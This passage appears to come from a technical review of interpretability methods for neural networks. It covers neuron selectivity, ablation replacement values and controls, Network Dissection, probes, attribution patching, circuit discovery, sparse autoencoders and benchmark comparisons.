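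Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They accounted for the contributions of at least twelve layers on only 3.3% of those prompts. Shilov and colleagues note that their search could have missed groups, so these figures are not upper limits. Other behaviour may need many more neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented related concepts.

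Researchers disagree about how typical the clear cases are. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to automatically describe all 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. The descriptions captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. In the image classifier InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Improving the architecture, while keeping the same size and training data, made 99–100% of them easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons can't explain that change, because their number stayed the same, but the result may not carry over to language models.

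Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single or dominant role, although some are polysemantic. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations among its expert neurons, which the model switches on selectively, raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. This shows that few of these neurons matter at any one moment, but a neuron could still matter for different reasons at different moments.

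In the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai reports how many neurons 23 models needed per token to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A list of the top 1% of neurons would therefore omit most of the neurons that even the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token, though one concept may need far fewer.

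## Ablation as a test of the units found

To find out whether the output depends on a unit's response, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and see whether the output changes. Pezeshki and colleagues gave the network a face with a digit on it, replaced each digit unit's activation with its average over photographs of faces alone, and ran the network downwards to draw a picture. In the examples they print, the faces came out cleaner than without the replacement.

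They give only pictures as evidence. They do not report how many units they replaced or how large the error was, and they did not try the same replacement on randomly chosen units. The missing control matters most, because the replacement values came from faces. If they had set all 100 top units to their face averages, the network would have drawn the same picture for every input, probably a blurred face with no digit. Resetting any large group of units could therefore make the picture more face-like, whether or not those units respond to digits. A better test would also reset an equal number of randomly chosen units for comparison, and would measure the error against the original photograph so that a generic face would not count as a success.

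### Choosing the replacement value

An ablated unit still passes a number to the next layer, and the researcher has to choose that number. The most common choices are zero and the unit's mean over a dataset. Another is the unit's value on a different input, either random or matched to the original except that it lacks the content under study.

Setting a unit to zero can remove a signal that the unit doesn't carry. Suppose that unit h is 4 on every input, so it carries no information about the input, and unit c is 1 for faces and 0 for everything else. A later unit outputs ReLU(h + c − 4), which is 1 for faces and 0 otherwise. Setting h to zero makes the total −3 for faces and −4 for other inputs, so the later unit outputs 0 for both and no longer distinguishes faces. Setting h to its mean of 4 leaves the later unit's output unchanged.

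*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state that never occurred in training. The damage in the example is all spoofing. Replacing a unit's value with its mean can also cause spoofing, since a unit that is always 0 or 1 may have a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes. A value from a random input is normal for the unit, but it may contradict the other units, for example by signalling a 7 while they signal a 3.

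To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's value with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and can't do better on average than the best one.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model, which had to infer from the start of a sentence that Mary gave the apple to John. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as using a value from a random prompt. They argued that spoofing caused about 89% of the damage from zeroing such a component. Values from matched prompts, which differed only in the names, did almost as little damage as the best constant.

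Hanna and colleagues recommend taking the replacement activation from another input because this avoids abnormal values. Li and Janson's results suggest that the other input should be matched to the original, since activations from random prompts typically did more damage than the mean activation.

Zero is not always a worse replacement than the mean. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting channels of an image classifier to their means did more damage than setting them to zero. The network used ReLU units, which often output 0, so zero may have been a more normal input to the later layers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each replacement as a dose, and finds that zero and the mean give different doses, some outside the normal range of activity. Researchers can check for this by plotting a unit's activations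 before choosing a replacement and repeating the test with a second value.

### What to compare the damage with

Removing almost any large group of units makes a network worse, so researchers need to know how much damage a comparable group would do. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, match their random components to the selected ones in both number and type. They then compute

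necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the selected set) / intact accuracy.

If accuracy is 80% in the intact model, 76% without the random set and 40% without the selected set, necessity is 0.45.

Ablating the same number of units can disturb a network by different amounts. If two units have similar outgoing weights, changing one's activation from 20 to 0 alters the next layer's input more than changing the other's from 1 to 0. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this in a vision model by adding disturbances as large as the ablation but unrelated to what the removed block computed.

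Removing the least selective units shows whether the selectivity score predicts damage. These units should be active, because a silent unit also has a score near zero and removing it does nothing. Including many silent units would make the selected ones look important by comparison.

Showing that the selected units are specific to a task also requires measuring the damage to an unrelated task, which none of these controls does. Li and Subramani did this with six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five language models. For each task, they selected the components that mattered most in at least half of the examples and set them to zero. For attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. For single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. The attention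 heads and blocks did much more damage than random ones on most tasks, so a random control alone would have made them look task-specific.

If removing a set of units harms task A but not task B, B may be easier or more robust. A double dissociation addresses this by also finding a set of units whose removal harms B but not A. Pezeshki and colleagues could have tested for one by resetting the face units to their averages over digit images and checking whether the digit survived.

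Han and colleagues found that removing neurons selected for one language task from large language models lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. The models made grammatical errors but mostly kept their ability to reason. When the researchers removed neurons for physical reasoning instead, the models wrote well-formed sentences with incorrect conclusions. AlKhamissi and colleagues had been unable to find an ability that remained intact after they removed their language units.

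### Selective units that are not needed, and needed units that are not selective

Setting a selective unit to zero may change nothing, either because no later unit gives its activation any weight or because the unit is redundant. Suppose units a and b are both 1 for faces and 0 for everything else, and the network reports a face whenever a + b is above 0.5. Either unit is enough to detect a face, so setting one to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero makes the network miss every face.

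If the network detects a face only when a + b is above 1.5, setting either unit to zero makes it miss every face, so each unit is now necessary but not sufficient. The activations of a and b are the same in both networks, so comparing activations could not reveal this difference.

Language models contain many such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds them by removing the main components for a task and measuring which of the remaining ones become more important. Testing units one at a time can also fail to predict the effect of removing a large group. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compared the effect of removing 100 neurons together with the sum of their separate effects. Across 50 groups of this size, the joint effect was positive in 90% of groups, while the sum was negative in all of them. The single-neuron scores were also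 mostly noise, since the rankings from two halves of the data agreed no better than chance.

A unit can also be necessary without being selective, like the constant unit h in the earlier example. Zeroing h would correctly show that the network relies on its value, and replacing it with its mean would correctly show that the network gets no information from it. Other units matter for almost everything a model does. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) ranks neurons by how much their activations change when the input is disturbed, then masks the highest-ranked ones. Masking only a handful severely impaired a model's language abilities.

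Removing the selected units tests whether they are necessary. To test whether they are sufficient, a researcher has to keep them and ablate all the others. Pezeshki and colleagues reset the digit units and write that the reconstruction then used only the face units, but any units selected for neither category were still active. Resetting every unit except the face units would have tested their claim.

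The two kinds of test can lead to different conclusions about how a network is organised. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for ten tasks in five language models. Circuits for different grammatical tasks had few components in common, which suggests separate mechanisms. But when the researchers ablated everything outside a circuit, circuits for one grammatical task did better on other grammatical tasks than on tasks such as reasoning. Grammatical tasks may therefore share some mechanisms that comparing component lists would miss.

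### Selectivity and importance in image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers were the first to debate whether a unit's selectivity predicts the effect of removing it. In three networks, trained respectively on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet, Morcos and colleagues set one unit or channel at a time to zero. They compared the rise in test loss with the unit's selectivity for the class that activated it most. The rank correlation was only 0.095 for MNIST and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where removing more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. On ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others.

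Pooling the layers may have exaggerated the negative correlation between selectivity and ablation damage, because selectivity rose with depth while the damage fell. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found most of the correlation in the early layers and none in the later ones. They concluded that selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance and that highly selective units might be harmful.

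Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides damage to single classes. In a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by 0.06 points. Removing a single unit from the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class for more than half of the units.

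Choosing the largest of 365 drops favours chance fluctuations, but a further control makes chance an unlikely explanation. Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's activations, removed one of the new coordinates at a time, and rotated back. The largest drops, also chosen from 365, were smaller than those for the original units.

Ablating more selective units tended to cause larger drops in accuracy on the most affected class, even though it reduced overall accuracy less. A unit's selectivity for each class also helped predict which class would be most affected. A simple classifier trained on units from three networks correctly predicted that class for 38% of the units in two others. Both 2018 results can therefore be true, because a unit can matter a great deal for a few classes and very little on average. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found some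 units that mattered for most classes, some for specific classes, and some for none.

Leavitt and Morcos objected to relying on ablation for this question. It removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit, so it cannot show whether the network needed to become selective in the first place. This is why they trained networks for or against selectivity, minimising

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity.

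A negative α, which discourages selectivity, reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 in a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the original network. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% at the strongest setting.

The network could have shifted its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity and found that these had become less selective too. They conclude that selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. However, a network that has already formed a bed-selective unit can still depend on it.

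### Chinese and English neurons

Two studies from 2026 show how much an ablation result can depend on how researchers choose the units and run the test. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu and colleagues compared Chinese and English neurons. They ranked the neurons by activation times gradient on 32 sentences per language, set the top-ranked ones to zero, and measured the loss on 12 other sentences per language. As a control, they also removed the same number of random neurons.

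Although the Chinese effect was significant in all 17 models, removing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. Only those five therefore showed a full double dissociation. Wu and colleagues found an overall effect in every model by adding the two differences together:

The score S is the sum of two differences. The first is the harm to Chinese minus the harm to English when the Chinese neurons are ablated, and the second is the harm to English minus the harm to Chinese when the English neurons are ablated.

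A positive sum is weaker evidence than a double dissociation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first difference was 9.8 and the second was −0.7, so the sum was 9.1 even though removing the English neurons harmed Chinese slightly more than English.

The sum has the advantage of staying the same if Chinese is more fragile. If removing either group adds an extra amount k to the loss on Chinese, the first difference rises by k and the second falls by k. Greater fragility could therefore explain why the Chinese effect looked so much more reliable, even if the models had equally specialised neurons for both languages.

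Wu and colleagues then ranked the neurons of nine models by the difference in activation between the languages, which is closer to a contrast localizer. The Chinese and English effects were now each significant in seven models. By these counts the asymmetry disappeared, although they describe it as reversed. Comparing activations found neurons that mattered more for the intended language in most of the models. However, they used only 12 test sentences per language and did not repeat the ablations using mean activations instead of zeros.

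### Agent neurons in larger models

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, studied neurons that respond to semantic roles, meaning who did what to whom, when and where. In "the dog bit the child", for example, the dog is the agent, the one who acts. They trained four small language models and looked for combinations of neurons whose activity differed between roles. From each layer, they selected up to 20 neurons with the most weight in those combinations.

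Researchers tested the agent neurons by setting their weights to zero, training the model further to answer questions about roles, and scoring its answers about agents. The score, F1, measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers repeated the test on two existing model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, but without further training after the ablation.

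| Model (millions of parameters) | Change without agent neurons | Change without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Own model (0.4) | −2.9 | Not reported |
| Own model (3.2) | −1.9 | Not reported |
| Own model (18.9) | +1.9 | Not reported |
| Own model (56.7) | +14.4 | Not reported |
| GPT-2 (124) | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-2 (355) | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia (70) | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| Pythia (160) | −1.5 | +0.2 |
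| Pythia (410) | +0.5 | +0.1 |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that agent neurons help small models but interfere with larger ones. The gain of 14.4 points is weak evidence for this, because it comes from a single training run with an unusually low starting score. The intact model scored 9.6 on agents, lower than the next two smaller models. Its overall score in this test was 5.4, compared with 65.8 in the main experiment after full training on the questions. Removing the neurons for place, time or manner also raised its overall score, so the intact model may just have had a poor training run.

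Training after the ablation can also let other neurons take over the lost function, so the test measures whether the model needs the removed neurons to learn about agents, not whether it was using them before. The tests on GPT-2 and Pythia avoid this problem, average five runs, and include random controls. In both families, the effect of removing agent neurons shrank to about zero as the models grew. Pythia's gain of 0.5 is smaller than its standard deviation of 1.5, so these results do not show that the neurons became harmful.

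The larger models may spread information about agents over more neurons. The limit of 20 neurons per layer could also explain part of the decline, since 20 neurons make up 3.9% of a feed-forward layer in the smallest of the four new models but only 0.65% in the largest. But neurons for time did not follow this pattern. Removing them lowered the score for time by 0.5 points in the smaller GPT-2 model and by 3.9 in the larger one.

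## Other ways of locating features

Both 2013 criteria need only a few sets of inputs and one run of the network per input. Other methods need more, such as labelled pixels, a trained classifier or a measure of the network's output, but they can identify what a unit responds to or estimate how much the output depends on that unit.

### Matching units to labelled image regions

A channel in an image classifier has an activation at every position in the picture, so a researcher can check where it is active as well as when. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used this to put names to channels. Their image collection, Broden, has labels for more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The method has four steps:

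1. Record the channel's activation at every position in every image, and find the value that only 0.5% of activations exceed.
2. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the image, and mark the pixels above that value.
3. For every concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are either. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
4. Name the channel after the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

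The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the marked region and the concept cover equally many pixels, a unit can reach it with only about 8% of its marked pixels on the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best published examples reach only 0.3, and that few units pass 0.04 in the network with the most interpretable units. But the method itself keeps the scores low, because a channel marks only about 0.5% of all positions. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a channel whose marks all fall on it can score only about 0.1.

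Human raters accepted 71% of the method's names for channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, counting only channels whose meaning people could agree on. They accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of the names written by people for those layers.

Bau and colleagues also rotated the 256 channels of that last layer at random. Rotation preserves all the information, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. So single channels in this layer matched nameable concepts far better than arbitrary directions did.

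Unlike the 2013 criteria, Network Dissection doesn't require the researcher to choose an aspect in advance. Location also helps to exclude irrelevant cues, since a channel that responds to snow will not match the region labeled as skiers. However, the method can't identify a concept that is missing from the labels. It also uses only the highest activations, so it misses channels whose activation drops when a concept is present. Like activation comparison, it measures whether a channel responds to a concept, not whether the network uses that response.

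A neuron's name can also fail on new images. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to draw the concept each neuron was named after, then measured how often the images activated that neuron. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 classifier, the average rate was 45% for names from Network Dissection and 86% for names from their own method. Their method uses the same test to remove names that fail, which may explain part of the difference.

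### Reading a concept from many units

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from all the activations in a layer:

p = σ(b + Σ wⱼhⱼ).

The researcher trains the weights wⱼ on labelled inputs and tests the probe on new ones. Its accuracy measures how well the concept can be read from the whole layer, even when no single unit is selective. The probe needs a larger set of labelled examples because it has to fit one weight per unit.

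The weights are a poor substitute for selectivity scores. Suppose unit 1 carries a face signal plus the brightness of the lighting, and unit 2 carries only the brightness:

h₁ = f + l and h₂ = l.

A probe can recover f exactly by computing h₁ − h₂, which gives the two units weights of equal size. But if faces have no effect on the lighting, adding a face leaves unit 2 unchanged, so its relative activity is 0. Whether the network needs unit 2 to detect faces depends on whether a later layer performs the same subtraction, which the probe can't show. This kind of mismatch may help explain why Antverg and Belinkov found that probe-based rankings were worse than a comparison of averages at finding neurons that affected a model's predictions.

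### Weighting a paired difference by a gradient

Attribution patching keeps the paired difference from 2013 and multiplies it by an estimate of how much the output depends on the unit. It needs matched pairs with different correct answers, and a measure L of the output, such as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the alternative. For unit j and one pair, the attribution is

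aⱼ = [hⱼ(original) − hⱼ(alternative)] × ∂L/∂hⱼ.

The bracketed term is the unit's relative activity for that pair. The gradient ∂L/∂hⱼ is the rate at which L changes with the unit's activation. Their product estimates how much L would change if the researcher replaced the unit's activation on one input with its activation on the other.

In this invented example, the larger difference has the smaller effect:

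| Unit | Original | Alternative | Difference | Gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

Unit A passes the 2013 threshold of 0.7 and unit B fails, but B has five times A's estimated effect on the output.

The gradient also prevents some of the cancellation that affects a signed average. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.4 higher for plural subjects than for singular ones, and half the pairs have a plural original, so the average difference is 0. L measures the preference for the plural verb in half the pairs and for the singular verb in the rest, so the gradient changes sign with the difference, and every pair adds to the score.

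Measuring these effects exactly takes a separate run for every unit, so a model with 1.3 million neurons would need 1.3 million runs per pair. Attribution patching needs only two forward runs and one backward run, which gives the gradients for all units at once.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the output isn't linear in the activation. If L = σ(10h − 5) and h goes from 0 to 1, L rises by 0.99. The gradient at either end is 0.066, so the estimated effect is 0.07. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two activations, which brings the estimate close to 0.99 if there are enough points.

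Features can also be located without matched pairs. Arora and colleagues also tried replacing the activation on the alternative input with 0, which turns the score into activation times gradient. For subject–verb agreement, circuits made of the inner neurons of feed-forward layers were still much smaller than circuits made of the other parts of the model they tried.

### Forty-six tasks in six large models

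Han and colleagues used attribution patching to test whether language models, like the human brain, have separate systems for language, formal reasoning, the physical world and other people. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. In one pair of prompts, changing "132 − 129" to "130 − 129" changes the answer from 3 to 1. In another, changing a character's win in a competition to a loss changes the answer from "joyful" to "sad". The researchers kept only pairs for which the model answered both prompts correctly, and only tasks on which it did so at least 60% of the time (guessing gives 25%).

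For each task, they summed each inner neuron's attributions at the last token and kept the top 0.1%, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the lists are the same length, they share about 23% and 6% of their neurons, respectively. Two random lists would have an overlap of only 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

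The researchers then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model worked on another. They replaced each activation with its value on the alternative version of the problem being solved. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
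|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning dominates the average of 25.9 because it supplies about two thirds of the within-domain task combinations. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to 19.1. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

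The size of the drops also depends on the replacement values. Activations from the alternative problem remove information and also push the model towards a specific wrong answer. In one 32-billion-parameter model, these values produced within-domain drops of 19.6 points for language and 5.6 for social reasoning, compared with 6.2 and 1.9 for mean activations. The within-domain drops were larger than the others with either replacement, so the evidence for specialisation is stronger than the evidence for how much each domain depends on its neurons.

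If the test materials alone produced the four groups, a model that can't do the tasks should show them too. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small. It got both versions right for 77% of language pairs but only 3% to 9% of pairs in the reasoning domains, usually because it preferred the same answer both times. Overlap was still 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, but the standardised effect was 0.37, compared with at least 0.68 in every large model. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57. This weaker grouping makes it unlikely that the materials explain the whole result. However, 0.1% of GPT-2 small's neurons is only about 37, which makes the overlaps noisier.

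Another possible explanation for the overlap in neurons is that tasks in the same domain use similar words. The researchers grouped the tasks by prompt similarity, using four measures, and compared the groups with the four domains on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Groups based on prompts scored between 0.04 and 0.39, while groups based on neuron lists scored 0.78. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after a statistical correction for prompt similarity. The remaining effect was 0.14 standard deviations when the correction used whole-sentence meaning, and between 0.38 and 0.47 with the other three measures. Similar meaning therefore probably accounts for some, but not all, of the overlap.

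### Finding a circuit

A list of important neurons does not show whether they are enough to do the task. Circuit discovery looks for a small part of the network that is. The researcher treats the network as a graph, whose nodes can be attention heads, feed-forward blocks or neurons, and scores the nodes or their connections, usually with a form of attribution patching. The highest-scoring ones form the circuit. The researcher then ablates everything else and computes the circuit's faithfulness,

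F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the output measure for the intact model, m_C for the circuit alone and m_∅ for the model with everything ablated. If the intact model favours the correct verb by 4, the fully ablated one by −4 and the circuit by 2.8, then F = 6.8/8 = 0.85.

Hanna and colleagues compared the smallest circuits that reached 0.85 in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the ten tasks were "formal", meaning they tested grammar or word meaning. The other five were "functional" and tested abilities such as recalling capitals or tracking objects. On average, the circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of the model's connections.

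The median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for two formal tasks, and 0.11 for two functional tasks or one of each. The difference between formal and functional tasks was clearer when one task's circuit ran on another task. Median faithfulness was then 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal and a functional task, depending on which kind the circuit came from.

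Han and colleagues found a much clearer division between domains in their neuron lists, probably in part because the lists were short. They kept only the top 0.1% of neurons, whereas a circuit has to include enough of the model to do the task. When they expanded the lists to the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, so the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap fell from 4.3 to 1.4.

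The choice of unit also matters. Hanna and colleagues scored connections between whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and every circuit included all the feed-forward blocks. Their neuron-level analysis used the outputs of these heads and blocks, not the neurons inside them.

The two studies also differed in how similar their tasks were. The five formal tasks in one study ranged from the gender of pronouns to categories such as "flower". Han and colleagues included three versions of determiner–noun agreement and nine arithmetic tasks, and such close variants raise the average overlap within a domain. Their models were also larger and had extra training to follow instructions, so the findings don't directly contradict each other.

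Li and Subramani checked whether a task's circuit is consistent across examples. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of nodes. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared in at least half of these sets, and measured how much of each example's set it covered. Median coverage was 88.6% for heads and blocks but 3.9% for inner neurons. In their ablations, however, neurons were specific to a task, while heads and blocks were not.

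The low consistency of neurons is compatible with the clear domains in the 46-task study. Adding up attributions over many problems can select a neuron that matters a lot in a few of them and very little in the rest. The resulting list of neurons may describe the task as a whole without describing how the model solves any single problem.

A more serious difficulty is that two gradient methods found quite different circuits for the same task. On the overlap measure, their circuits scored 0.23 when made of heads and blocks and 0.16 when made of neurons. Circuits of heads and blocks that the same method found for two different tasks scored 0.56, so changing the method altered these circuits more than changing the task did.

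### Learned features in place of units

A sparse autoencoder replaces the units themselves. It turns a layer's activations x into a longer list f of rarely active features:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre.

Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while penalising feature activity. If a layer represents more concepts than it has units (superposition), the longer list of features can give each concept its own coordinate.

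Each feature has one number per input, so the scores for hidden units work for features as well. A researcher can compute a feature's variance across a set of faces, or its average change when a face is added. For attribution patching, the estimated effect of feature k is

aₖ = [fₖ(original) − fₖ(alternative)] × (dₖ · ∇ₓL),

where dₖ is the direction in which the feature changes the layer's activations, and ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to those activations.

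Arora and colleagues ranked features this way and found that circuits of inner neurons were about as small as circuits of features. They used 300 pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and evaluated the circuits on 40 new pairs. Features also have drawbacks. They require training an autoencoder for each layer, the autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out part of the activations, and one concept may split into several features.

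Li and Subramani compared features and neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. Ablating a task's own features removed 28.3% more of the original accuracy than ablating another task's features. For neurons, the difference was 29.7%. Feature circuits were only slightly more consistent across examples than neuron circuits, so learned features did not solve the problem of inconsistency.

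Ordinary neurons can also show intermediate steps of reasoning. Arora and colleagues asked a Llama model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with high attributions. They sorted 23 that had clear automatic descriptions into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. The search needed neither an autoencoder nor matched pairs, although the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand.

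### Benchmark results

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on the same models and tasks. One part tests circuits. Its main score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 as the circuit grows from a tiny share of the connections to all of them, so 0 is best. These are the means over 11 combinations of model and task, calculated from the published results:

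| Method | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching of connections, with integrated gradients | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.39 |
| Similarity of activations, with no intervention or gradient | 0.61 |
| Random scores | 0.72 |

The similarity-based method keeps a connection if the output of one part resembles the input of the next. It was only slightly better than random, which suggests that gradients provide a lot of information that activations alone don't. The benchmark puts whole nodes at a disadvantage because it counts each one as all its outgoing connections.

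Exact patching was not always better than the gradient estimate. When the task was to infer who received an object, exact patching scored 0.02 on GPT-2 (lower is better). On a Qwen model, it scored 0.49, worse than the basic gradient estimate's 0.15. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching suffered because it was so slow that they had to use fewer examples.

The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find the features that encode a named variable, such as the country a city belongs to. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces the values of the selected features with their values from another input, and checks whether the output changes as it should if those features encode the variable. For example, replacing the features for "country" should change the model's answer about which country the city is in, but not its answer about which language is spoken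 there.

Distributed alignment search learns a subspace (a set of directions in the layer's activations) for this purpose, adjusting the directions until the replacements have the predicted effect. The benchmark instead learns which features to select when they are single coordinates, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or autoencoder features. The table gives the percentage of replacements with the predicted result, averaged over the layers and variables of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

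| Features replaced | Multiple choice | Science questions | Facts about cities | Carrying in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace | 85.8 | 81.5 | 65.0 | 42.5 |
| Single coordinates | 74.8 | 74.8 | 58.7 | 40.0 |
| Autoencoder features | 65.5 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 35.0 |
| Principal components | 56.8 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 34.5 |
| All activations | 57.0 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 32.0 |

The learned subspace did best on all four tasks, as expected, since it is the only method that fits its directions to the variable. More surprisingly, single coordinates did better than autoencoder features on all four. These coordinates belong to the running total between blocks, where single units have no obvious special status. The comparison did not include the inner neurons. None of the methods found good evidence of a variable for carrying the one. The models may not add numbers that way, or they may represent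 the carry in a form these methods can't find.

Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects both helped to find circuits. For named variables, methods that use nonlinear functions worked substantially better. These methods can find variables that no set of directions captures, but their results are even less like a list of hidden units.

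### The methods side by side

The table uses the distinction between response, readability and use. A forward run computes the network's output, and a backward run computes the gradients.

| Method | Data needed | Cost | Unit of analysis | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance criterion | A same-aspect set | One forward run per input | Single unit | Response to differences within an aspect |
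| Relative activity | Matched pairs | Two forward runs per pair | Single unit | Response to added content |
| Network Dissection | Images with labelled regions | One forward run per image | Single channel | Response, with a location and a name |
| Linear probe | Labelled inputs | One forward run per input, plus training a classifier | Weighted combination of units | Readability |
| Attribution patching | Usually matched pairs, and an output measure | Two forward runs and one backward run per pair, or more with integrated gradients | Unit, feature or connection | Estimated use |
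| Circuit discovery | The same as attribution patching | The same, plus runs with everything else ablated | Connected parts of the network | Tested sufficiency for a task |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled inputs, then any of the sets above | Training one autoencoder per layer | Learned feature | Depends on the score that ranks the features |
| Learned subspace | Input pairs and a named variable | Training for each variable, layer and position | Set of directions | Tested use of the variable |
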